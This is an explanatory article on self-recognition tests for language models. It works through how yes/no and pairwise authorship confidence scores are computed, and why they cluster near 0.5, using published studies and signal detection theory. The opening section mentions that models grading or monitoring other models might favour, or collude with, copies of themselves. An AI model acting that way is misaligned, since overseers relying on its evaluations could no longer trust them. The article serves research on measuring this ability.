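# Confidence scores near 0.5 in tests of whether a language model recognises its own text

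## How a self-recognition test produces a confidence score

A self-recognition test asks a large language model, a program trained to predict how text continues, whether it wrote a given passage. Self-recognition here means only the ability to tell text the model generated from text by other models or people, and does not imply that the model has a sense of self. The model normally has no record of its earlier conversations, so it has to judge from the passage alone. Researchers care about the answer partly because language models now grade and monitor the output of other models. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, warn that a model doing this work may favour text from copies of itself or collude with those copies.

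Many of these tests convert the model's answer into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the model's confidence that it wrote the text. In several studies, these scores cluster around 0.5. Such a score may mean that the model is answering at random, but researchers calculate the scores in several ways, and some of these can give 0.5 even when the model's answers are far from random.

### The individual test and the pairwise test

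Near-0.5 scores became familiar through the tables in an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which examined whether models that prefer their own writing do so because they recognise it. The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, in which every article comes with a human-written summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (a small, openly available model from Meta) summarised the same articles, in one sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and in three or four short highlight lines for CNN/DailyMail. To remove easy giveaways, the researchers matched punctuation and initial capitals to the human summaries, stripped bullet points and cut opening phrases that announced the highlights. The resulting texts are short and plain, with little room for style, which makes this a hard version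 of the task.

The same three models then served as evaluators, the models that judge who wrote a text. The generator is whoever wrote it. In the individual test, the evaluator receives the article and one summary. The user in the prompt claims to have several summaries, "some written by you and some written by others", and to have lost track of which is which. The user then asks, "Can you tell me whether you wrote this summary?" The evaluator may answer only "Yes" or "No".

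In the pairwise test, the evaluator receives the article with two summaries, one of them its own. It must answer "1" or "2" to identify the one it wrote. The prompt does not include who wrote the other summary.

The pairwise test is easier because the evaluator can compare two texts. It also removes a decision that the individual test requires, which is how sure to be before saying yes. In perception experiments, a person watching for very dim flashes may truthfully answer "no, I saw nothing" on every trial, yet still choose correctly when made to say whether the flash was in the top or bottom half of the screen. St. Amand and colleagues ran both formats on 21 models and found that most scored closer to chance in the individual test. In Panickssery and colleagues' individual test, too, nearly all the scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were within 0.02 of 0.5.

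### From one answer to one number

Before a model emits a word it computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Say that after the individual prompt "Yes" has probability 0.36 and "No" has 0.24, while the remaining 0.40 lies on other tokens. Panickssery and colleagues divide the probability of the answer that means "mine" by the sum for both answers:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.24} = 0.60$$

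The confidence score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If a model gives "Yes" 0.36 and "No" 0.24, the score is 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 has no effect. The score would also be 0.60 if "Yes" had 0.0006 and "No" had 0.0004, with nearly all the remaining probability on the first word of a refusal such as "I cannot determine that". The score would then reflect only a thousandth of the total probability, even though the model was about to decline the question. A confidence score therefore means little without the combined probability of the two answers.

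Some of the missing probability may be on other spellings of the same answer, because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, studied the related question of whether models can judge if their own multiple-choice answers are correct, and added up the common variants of "True" and of "False" before dividing. If the missing 0.40 in the example included 0.04 on "yes" and 0.20 on "no", the totals would be 0.40 for yes and 0.44 for no. The confidence would fall from 0.60 to about 0.48, which would change the verdict from yes to no without any change in the model.

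For the pairwise test, the calculation uses "1" and "2" in place of "Yes" and "No". Models often have a position bias, meaning they tend to choose the first text, or the second, whatever the texts contain. Panickssery and colleagues therefore show the evaluator every pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the two confidences. If an evaluator gives its own summary a confidence of 0.70 in first place and 0.44 in second place, its score for the pair is 0.57.

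Two other numbers are also called confidence, and they need not agree with this one. The first is a figure that the model writes out. *PIE* (2025) prompts the model for an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten verbal classes, which go from "Less than even" to "Better than even" in the middle, with no option for exactly even. Both prompts concern the correctness of an answer, though the wording would also work for authorship. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that written confidence is practical for closed models, whose token probabilities outsiders cannot read. But a model may write "50%" because that is a common thing to write when unsure, whatever the relative probabilities of its "Yes" and "No" tokens would have been.

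The other number is the share of "Yes" answers from asking the same question about the same text many times. If the software draws each token at exactly its computed probability (temperature 1), the share of "Yes" among the usable replies approaches 0.60 in the example, give or take about 0.05 after a hundred usable replies. If it always takes the most probable token (temperature 0), and no other token has a probability above 0.36, every reply is "Yes" and the share is 1.00. Below, "confidence" means the figure from token probabilities unless stated otherwise.

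### Discrimination, calibration, response bias and base rate

Discrimination is the degree to which an evaluator's confidence is higher on its own texts than on others'. It can be perfect even when every score is near 0.5. If an evaluator gives 0.52 to every text it wrote and 0.48 to every text it did not write, a threshold of 0.5 sorts them all correctly.

An evaluator that gives 0.52 to every text it wrote and 0.48 to every other text sorts them perfectly, but its calibration is very poor. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency, so 70% of the texts that get 0.70 should be the model's own. In this example, all of the texts at 0.52 are its own, and none of those at 0.48 are. An evaluator can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to sort the texts, as when it gives 0.5 to every text in a set of which it wrote half.

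Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, yes or no, regardless of who wrote the text. An evaluator that says "no" to 95 of 100 texts of its own and to 95 of 100 texts by others has a strong response bias and does not discriminate between the two groups. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) put a yes/no authorship question to ten models and found that most of them rarely said yes. The paper quotes a passage of GPT-5's reasoning in which the model was "leaning towards saying 'no'" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea. Such an answer reflects a rule for when to claim a text at least as much as an estimate of who wrote it.

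The base rate is the share of texts in the test that the evaluator wrote. In each collection that Bai and colleagues built, each of the ten models had written 100 of the 1,000 texts, so the base rate was 10%. Answering "no" for every text would have given 90% accuracy, so the researchers used 90% as the baseline, and most of the models scored below it.

### When 0.5 is the uninformed answer

The base rate also settles what a judge who learns nothing from the text ought to believe. Write $\pi$ for the base rate and $L$ for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this text is if the evaluator wrote it than if somebody else did. Bayes' rule then gives

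$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times L$$

for a judge whose confidence $c$ follows the evidence. When the text carries no usable information, $L = 1$ and $c = \pi$. The uninformed answer is the base rate. With the collections of Bai and colleagues that would be 0.1, and a judge who said 0.5 to everything there would be badly wrong about how often it was the author. For 0.5 to be the uninformed answer, half the texts have to be the judge's own, and the judge needs some reason to think so.

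The pairwise test meets both conditions by design. Exactly one of the two texts is the evaluator's own, the question makes this clear, and swapping the order of the texts puts the evaluator's text in each position once.

The 2024 prompt for the individual test does not say what proportion of the summaries the evaluator wrote, only "some" and "some". The study's individual tables cover five sources: the three evaluators, the human writers and Claude 2, a model from Anthropic. With one summary from each source per article, an evaluator's own share is one in five, so a judge who knew this but could not recognise style should have answered 0.2. The evaluators did not know the proportion. A model could equally assume that it has written hardly any of the world's news summaries and answer close to 0. A raw confidence of 0.5 under this prompt would therefore involve guesses about both the proportion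 and the author, and the score cannot separate the two.

St. Amand and colleagues closed this gap in their 2026 prompt by telling the model that the response comes from a set, half of which it wrote and half of which a different language model wrote. They also presented each text twice, swapping which of the digits "1" and "2" meant "mine", so that a bias toward one digit could not be mistaken for a judgement about authorship. Bai and colleagues tried a weaker hint, that one of the ten models in the study had written the text, and their main results still held.

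Even with the proportion in the prompt, a token probability is not a measure of the model's belief. A model that cannot tell whether it wrote a text, with even odds either way, might always answer "No", and "No" could then get a probability of 0.99. Inability to tell produces a confidence of 0.5 only if the model also splits its answers in line with the odds.

### Five quantities reported as 0.5

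Studies differ in how they process the answers, and at least five different results can appear in a paper as "0.5".

| Quantity | Calculation | What gives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | Probability of "Yes" divided by the sum for "Yes" and "No", on one text | Both answers equally probable |
| Order-averaged confidence | Mean of the confidences in the own text over both orders of a pair | 0.5 in each order, or two orders that cancel |
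| Normalised score | Confidence on the own text divided by the sum of the confidences on the own text and on another | Equal confidence on both texts, whether high or low |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the share of own texts judged correctly and the share of other texts judged correctly | Random guessing, or the same answer every time |
| AUC | Probability that a random own text gets higher confidence than a random other text | No tendency for own texts to rank higher |

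Panickssery and colleagues report confidence averaged over both text orders for the pairwise test. For the individual test, they report the normalised score so that readers can compare the two formats. Most of the raw confidences were far from 0.5 before normalisation. St. Amand and colleagues count right and wrong answers and report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the model's own texts and other texts. They note that a model that always gives the same answer and a model that guesses will both score 0.5.

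AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), depends only on the ranking of the scores. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports AUC for telling models' news summaries from human ones, and gives it in percent, so chance is 50. The scores come from the models' internal activations and from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, rather than from answers to a yes/no question.

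These measures can give very different results for the same evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.90 to every text of its own and 0.80 to every other text. Its raw confidence on its own texts is 0.90, and its normalised score is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.53. Its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5, because it says yes to everything and so gets all of its own texts right and all the others wrong. Its AUC is 1.0, because it always ranks its own texts above the others. Someone who read only the normalised score or the balanced accuracy would wrongly conclude that the evaluator had little or no ability to distinguish its own texts.

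### An average of 0.5 and a cluster at 0.5

The published figure is usually a mean over a whole dataset, so a figure near 0.5 can also come from confident scores that average out. If an evaluator gives 0.50 to each of 100 texts it wrote, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is zero. If it gives 0.95 to fifty of them and 0.05 to the other fifty, the mean is still 0.50, but the standard deviation is 0.45 and the evaluator is confidently wrong about half the texts. It may recognise its sports summaries but not its political ones, for example, which would be worth checking.

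Only scores for single texts can distinguish these cases. Panickssery and colleagues plot such scores for GPT-3.5 in the pairwise test on XSUM, where further training on examples from 500 articles made the confidences more extreme. Their tables for the individual test report only means. When confidence is averaged over the two orders, the score for each order is also needed, since a single 0.5 may be the mean of 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other.

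When the scores for single texts cluster tightly around 0.5, there are three possible explanations. The model may be unable to tell its own texts from others', since a test with even odds should then give a score of roughly 0.5. It may detect something about authorship, but response bias or poor calibration keeps this from showing in its answer. Or the scoring rule may have produced the 0.5 from confidences that were far from it, by averaging across two orders or dividing by a sum. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model.

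## The case that the model cannot tell

Someone who cannot tell whether they wrote a text, but knows that half the texts in the test are theirs, should answer 0.5 every time. If language models are in this position, a cluster of scores at 0.5 correctly reflects their lack of evidence and does not indicate a fault in the model or the test.

### Why 0.5 is a calibrated answer

On a balanced test, where half the texts are the judge's own, a constant 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidences, which counts an own text as 1 and any other text as 0. A constant 0.5 misses by 0.5 on every text, so its Brier score is 0.25. More generally, if a judge gives the same confidence $c$ to every text and a share $\pi$ of the texts are its own, the score is

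$$B = \pi(1-c)^2 + (1-\pi)c^2 = \pi(1-\pi) + (c-\pi)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c = \pi$, so a judge with no evidence cannot do better than report the base rate. On a balanced test, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 0.9 gives 0.41 and answering 0.95 or 0.05 at random gives about 0.45. But a score near 0.25 does not prove that a judge cannot recognise its own texts, because the perfect sorter that gives 0.52 to its own texts and 0.48 to all others scores 0.23.

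A real model's probability of "Yes" will vary with a text's topic, wording and length, so it won't be exactly 0.5 every time. But if the model cannot tell who wrote the texts, these factors should affect its scores for its own texts and for other texts about equally. Its average scores should then be close to 0.5, some above and some below, and should move away from 0.5 only when the other author's writing looks clearly different.

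### The scores on news summaries

Llama 2's results fit this prediction well. The table gives the normalised scores that Panickssery and colleagues report for the individual test, before any further training. Each number compares the evaluator's confidence in its own summaries with its confidence in summaries from one other source.

| Evaluator and collection | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-3.5 | Against Llama 2 | Against humans | Against Claude 2 |
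|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.495 | 0.498 | – | 0.502 | 0.495 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.501 | 0.495 | – | 0.495 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.500 | – | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.493 | – | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | – | 0.526 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.561 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | – | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.634 |

(The paper prints two tables under the caption for self-recognition on CNN/DailyMail. The second, in which GPT-4 ranges only from 0.516 to 0.536, appears to hold scores for how much each model prefers its own summaries, so the figures above come from the first.)

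Llama 2's eight scores average 0.498, with three above 0.5 and five below. Even against human writers, its score is slightly above 0.5 in one collection and slightly below in the other. It scored only slightly higher on the easier pairwise test, with 0.514 on XSUM and 0.505 on CNN/DailyMail, though averaging over the two orders of each pair can also produce such figures. GPT-3.5 scores close to 0.5 against the other models and higher only against humans, at 0.581 and 0.518. Whether a score like 0.514 differs reliably from 0.5 depends on the number of texts and how much their scores vary.

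GPT-4 is the exception. When GPT-4 and Llama 2 each judge themselves against the other on XSUM, they read the same two sets of summaries, but GPT-4 scores 0.638 and Llama 2 scores 0.495. The summaries must therefore differ in some way that affects GPT-4's answers, so identical texts cannot explain Llama 2's score. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rule, because dividing by a sum compresses differences between high confidences, and Llama 2 leaned towards "yes" while GPT-4 leaned strongly towards "no".

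GPT-4 may also have responded to the quality of the text rather than its authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they judged best. A strong writer with this habit would seem to recognise itself, because its own text would often be the best available, while a weak writer would score at or below 0.5. GPT-4's scores fit this habit, so even they do not establish that it recognised its own writing. The same paper notes that Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

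### Ten newer models

The models in that table date from 2023 or earlier. Bai and colleagues tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, and argued that models cannot recognise their own text. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. These were essays, explanations and creative pieces, written from 20 prompts on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. The study counted yes and no answers, so it provides no confidence scores.

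Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below the 90% a model would score by always answering "no". Individual models ranged from 47.9% to 90.0% on the short texts and from 11.4% to 90.0% on the long ones. Bai and colleagues had expected accuracy to rise with length, because longer texts contain more clues to style. They took the drop as a sign that the extra text only strengthened the models' mistaken beliefs.

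The models differed greatly in how often they claimed a text as their own. DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and GPT-5 almost never did, which in GPT-5's case fits its stated reluctance to claim a text without certainty. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts. Gemini rejected most of the short texts and claimed most of the long ones. The lowest accuracy, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a score that low requires claiming at least 786 of the 900 texts that others wrote.

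The low accuracies do not support the study's conclusion that the models consistently fail at self-recognition, because accuracy depends heavily on how often a model answers yes. A model that cannot recognise its own text, and answers yes for a share $q$ of the texts, will on average be right on $0.9 - 0.8q$ of them. Such a model would score 82.1% by answering yes about 10% of the time and 72.3% by answering yes about 22% of the time. The fall between the two collections could therefore come entirely from the models answering yes more often. Gemini alone accounts for more than a third of the fall, since it is one of ten models in the average and its accuracy dropped by at least 36.5 points.

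### What F1 adds

Bai and colleagues knew that a model could reach high accuracy by saying no, so they also reported F1. This measure combines precision, the share of a model's yeses that are correct, with recall, the share of its own texts to which it says yes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All the models had an F1 below 0.30, and the paper takes 0.10 as the result of guessing. But the F1 of a guesser depends on how often it says yes. If it says yes to a share $q$ of the texts, its precision is the base rate, here 0.10, and its recall is $q$. Its expected F1 is therefore $0.2q/(0.1+q)$, which increases with $q$. The first four rows below are evaluators with no ability to recognise their own text, and the last two are invented evaluators with some ability.

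| Evaluator | Yes to own texts (of 100) | Yes to others' texts (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Says yes at random 10% of the time | 10 | 90 | 82% | 0.10 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 450 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Always says yes | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Can tell a little, rarely says yes | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Can tell a little, often says yes | 50 | 225 | 72.5% | 0.27 |

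The cautious evaluator in the fifth row claims its own texts at nine times the rate it claims others', but its F1 is lower than that of a random guesser who says yes 10% of the time. The evaluator in the last row claims its own texts at twice the rate it claims others', but its accuracy is far below the 90% baseline and its F1 is below 0.30. Neither accuracy nor F1 isolates the ability to tell one's own texts from others', and the reported results are compatible with either no ability or a modest one.

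An F1 above 0.10 is equally weak evidence that a model can tell. Bai and colleagues point out that GLM, Claude and Gemini got their higher scores by wrongly claiming many texts, and the table supports this, since always saying yes gives an F1 of 0.18. They are less convincing when they argue that other models had high precision because they said no to nearly everything. A guesser's expected precision is 10% however rarely it says yes. High precision would be a sign that the model could tell, although a handful of yeses would be too few to rely on.

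The table also shows how often each model said yes to its own texts and how often it said yes to the others'. If the two rates are equal, the answers contain no sign of self-recognition, whatever the accuracy or F1.

### Naming one author among ten

The study's other task better supports its conclusion. Each model saw a text with a list of all ten models and had to name the one that wrote it. The overall success rate was between 10% and 11% in both collections, compared with 10% for random guessing. (The paper gives 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones in one place, and the reverse in another.)

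This baseline does not change when a model favours certain answers. Each of the ten models wrote the same number of texts, so a guesser who always names GPT-4.1 is right 10% of the time, the same as one who names all ten equally often. To beat 10% over the whole collection, a model has to name an author more often on that author's texts than on others'. These models barely did, and the intervals the paper gives for its two figures include 10%. Those intervals are about as wide as 1,000 predictions would produce, but the paper reports 10,000 per collection. With 10,000 independent predictions, 10.9% would be clearly above chance, though still less than one percentage point better than guessing.

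A preference for famous names still affected the result. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, though these families wrote only 40% of the texts. Because so few answers named the other six models, accuracy on the long texts could not have exceeded 42.3%. Actual accuracy was well below that, so the preference alone does not explain the failure, but it could have hidden some weaker ability to recognise their own texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. A model that never names itself gets all of its own texts wrong, even if it reacts to them differently in some other way. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right on all of its own texts and no others.

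Some models had trouble with the names as well as the texts. When the researchers asked "Who are you?" ten times, GLM called itself Claude half the time, and the other models always gave the right family. But GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option in its reasoning, in the belief that no such model had been released. It could fail to recognise its own name in this way even if it recognised its own style perfectly.

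Another piece of GPT-5's reasoning is better evidence of inability, because GPT-5 noticed a real clue to the author but connected it with the wrong model. It attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", which it described as a habit of Claude's. Gemini had written the text. Bai and colleagues counted "not merely" in the long texts and found that Gemini used it most and that Claude did not share the habit.

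Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from *AwarenessBench*, which tests 15 abilities, including self-recognition. The model continues a 128-character opening, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. In one task the model picks which of the two authors it is. In the other it sees the pair with labels for the two authors, then matches a new pair of texts to those labels. Chance is 50% in both. The researchers report that nearly all of their 18 models beat chance across the abilities. The benchmark is easier than naming one model among ten, because the other author is always human. A model can also solve the matching task without self-recognition, by comparing the new texts with the labelled examples.

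### Whether models write too much alike

If models write in nearly the same way, there may be little for any of them to recognise. A text that two models are about equally likely to produce has a likelihood ratio close to 1. On a balanced test, a calibrated judge would give confidences between 0.47 and 0.52 for ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. Similar writing could therefore produce a tight cluster like the one the tests show.

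There is good evidence that different models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts that mean almost the same thing have a similarity near 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, so no judge could tell from the text alone which of them wrote it.

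Similarity is high partly because the models were answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These answers still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with random pairs of answers, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2, and they caution in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. They also did not collect human answers to the same requests.

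*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares models with people on creative tasks. Models' answers were more alike than people's, even among one-word answers, where differences in length and structure could not explain the result. This helps explain GPT-3.5's scores on the news summaries. If models resemble one another more than they resemble people, a model should be best at telling its own text from a person's, as GPT-3.5 was.

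The same research also suggests that models leave traces in their writing. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most similar, which typically came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer. Answers from the same model therefore tend to group together. Embeddings mostly capture meaning, so two texts can score as very similar and still differ in punctuation, rhythm or favourite words, which can help identify an author.

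Small differences of this kind add up over a long text. If each word of a model's text adds an average of 0.01 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the ratio is about 1.35 after 30 words, the length of an XSUM summary. A judge who could measure it would have a confidence of 0.57. After 500 words, the ratio is about 148 and the confidence is 0.99. Similar writing is therefore a plausible explanation for scores near 0.5 on one-sentence summaries, but a much weaker one for failure on 500-word essays. The evaluators may be unable to use the differences that exist.

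Training GPT-3.5 showed that even short summaries contain differences a model can use to recognise its own. Panickssery and colleagues trained it to pick out its own summaries from pairs based on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, then gave it the individual test on the other 500. Its scores rose from about 0.50 to 0.721 against GPT-4, 0.723 against Llama 2 and 0.806 against Claude 2, whose summaries were not in the training pairs. Training it to count vowels instead left all three scores between 0.497 and 0.508. Llama 2's scores against the other four sources were still between 0.499 and 0.508 after training on its own summaries, although the training had taught it to answer "1" or "2" and the individual test asked for "Yes" or "No".

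## The case that a biased answer hides a signal

GPT-3.5's improvement after training showed that even short summaries contain clues to their author. A model without that training may already respond to some of those clues and still answer "no" to almost every text, because its answer depends on both how much evidence it has and how much it requires to say "yes". Signal detection theory measures these two factors separately. Psychologists adopted it from radar research in the 1950s because people who hear a faint tone equally well can differ in how readily they report it.

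### Evidence and a threshold

The theory assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence that the judge wrote it. The judge's own texts give more evidence on average, but some texts by others give more than some of its own. The judge answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate $H$ is the share of its own texts that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of other texts that get one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

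In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a normal curve, and both curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit. Put zero midway between the two averages, so that own texts average $d'/2$ and other texts average $-d'/2$, and call the threshold $c$. Then

$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. The function $z$ does the reverse and turns a share into a number of standard deviations: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Applying $z$ to both rates, then subtracting one from the other or adding them, gives

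$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The distance $d'$ (d-prime) measures discrimination, and the criterion $c$ measures response bias. A judge with $c = 0$ misses its own texts as often as it wrongly claims texts by others. A positive $c$ means the judge is biased towards answering no.

### What balanced accuracy loses

All four evaluators in this table have a $d'$ of about 0.80.

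| Yes to own texts | Yes to other texts | Criterion $c$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.6% | 34.4% | 0 | 0.656 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.24 | 0.575 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2.47 | 0.509 |
| 95% | 80% | −1.24 | 0.575 |

The evaluator that says yes to 2% of its own texts and 0.2% of others' claims its own ten times as often, but a balanced accuracy of 0.509 looks like guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of own texts judged correctly, $H$, and the share of other texts judged correctly, $1 - F$:

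$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

The score therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, which has to be small when both are near 0 or both are near 1. If the rates are equal, the score is exactly 0.5, so the equal weighting that St. Amand and colleagues use gives the same score to a model that guesses and a model that never changes its answer. The weighting removes the credit for a bias, but it doesn't restore a signal that the bias has hidden.

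Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, so if the false-alarm rate stays fixed, a ten-point rise in the hit rate adds only half as much, five points, to balanced accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with the evaluator's rating lead over the generator on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. With the texts in the user's message, accuracy rose by 0.15 for every 100 points of lead in the pairwise test and by 0.06 in the individual test. After they allowed for the halving in the individual test, the pairwise slope was only about 1.3 times as steep as the individual one.

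F1 can even rank evaluators in the wrong order. In the earlier F1 table, the two invented evaluators that had some ability to recognise their own text scored 0.09 and 0.27. Their $d'$ values are 0.89 and 0.67, so the evaluator with the lower F1 is better at recognising authorship.

Because $z$ is infinite at 0 and 1, $d'$ is undefined for a model that never says yes. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a yes to each group's count and one text to its total. On a test with 100 own texts and 900 others, this turns zero yeses into rates of 0.50% and 0.06%, so a model that said no to everything gets a $d'$ of about 0.68. If the groups are the same size, the two corrected rates are equal and this false signal disappears. Anyone computing $d'$ for the models that almost never claimed a text in the study by Bai and colleagues would have to account for the effect of unequal group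 sizes.

### The raw confidences on news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues published the raw confidences from their individual test, averaged over both news collections. The evaluator's own texts are in bold.

| Evaluator | Llama 2's texts | GPT-3.5's texts | GPT-4's texts | Human texts | Log-odds gap, own minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | **0.725** | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.00 |
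| GPT-3.5 | 0.860 | **0.878** | 0.885 | 0.769 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.030 | **0.039** | 0.013 | 1.13 |

None of these numbers is near 0.5. GPT-4 leans heavily towards "no", whoever wrote the text, and the other two lean towards "yes". The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which turns 0.5 into zero and spreads out confidences near 0 and 1. GPT-4's confidence is only 0.026 higher for its own summaries than for human ones, but the gap in log-odds is 1.13, larger than GPT-3.5's.

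The same figures give a rough estimate of how GPT-4's yes/no answers would score. If software draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, the average confidence equals the expected rate of yes answers. GPT-4 would then answer yes for 3.9% of its own summaries and 1.3% of the human ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and a $d'$ of 0.46. GPT-3.5 would have a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and a $d'$ of 0.43. Measured by $d'$, GPT-3.5 separates its own summaries from human ones almost as well as GPT-4 does, although Panickssery and colleagues call GPT-4 the only discerning model in the individual test.

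GPT-3.5's answers distinguish models from people but hardly distinguish one model from another, so it is probably not detecting its own authorship. It gives GPT-4's summaries a score of 0.885, slightly higher than the score it gives its own. The gap between GPT-4's scores for its own summaries and for GPT-3.5's is 0.27, much smaller than the gap between its scores for its own and for human ones.

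These gaps are approximate, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. GPT-4's average of 0.039 could come from a score of 0.039 on every summary, or from scores near 1 on about four in a hundred and near 0 on the rest.

GPT-4's confidence score for Llama 2's summaries is 0.195, five times the 0.039 for its own. Dividing 0.039 by the sum of the two gives 0.17, but the paper's normalised scores for the same comparison are 0.638 and 0.619, which would mean that GPT-4 usually favoured its own summaries. A few Llama 2 summaries with very high scores could in principle explain the discrepancy, but so could an error in one of the results. It is safer to draw no conclusion from the 0.195 figure.

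### A signal behind very few yeses

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports a clearer case in newer models. Students wrote short German chat messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics. Both models then judged whether a human or an AI had written each message and rated their confidence, under five versions of the prompt. Under every version, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

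The models' confidence ratings contained much more information than their answers. GPT-5.4 gave a randomly chosen AI message a higher rating for "AI" than a randomly chosen human one 53% to 73% of the time, depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 69% to 90% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ between about 0.7 and 1.8 under the normal-curve model. GPT-5.4's lowest figure is barely above chance, so its result depends on the prompt's wording. Laubrock's question was easier than self-recognition in one respect, because the models had to separate AI messages from human ones but not say which AI had written them.

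### How easily the threshold moves

Separating a model's threshold (the criterion) from its discrimination ($d'$) is useful only if the threshold can change while discrimination stays roughly the same. Laubrock tested this on six smaller open models, in versions from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Over 72 comparisons, stating the higher share moved the criterion by 1.19 on average. It moved towards "AI" in 48 comparisons and did not move in the other 24, where the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both prompts. $d'$ changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. The order of the two options also had a large effect. One model, OLMo 2, called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

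If the stated share of its own texts rose from 20% to 80%, a judge that took that share at face value would raise its log-odds by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The base versions' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Telling a model that half the texts are its own, as St. Amand and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution, but it may not set the threshold at the neutral point.

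Refusals show a similar pattern. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counted a refusal as a yes and an unsafe request as the signal, and changed the instructions that 13 models received before each request. Instructions to put refusal first gave an average criterion of 0.30, against 0.55 for instructions to put answering first, and all 13 models moved in that direction. The effect on $d'$ was smaller and less consistent. It averaged 2.46 under the answering instructions and 2.25 under instructions to rely on evidence. (For the three proprietary models, the analysis rests on only 28 to 30 requests each.)

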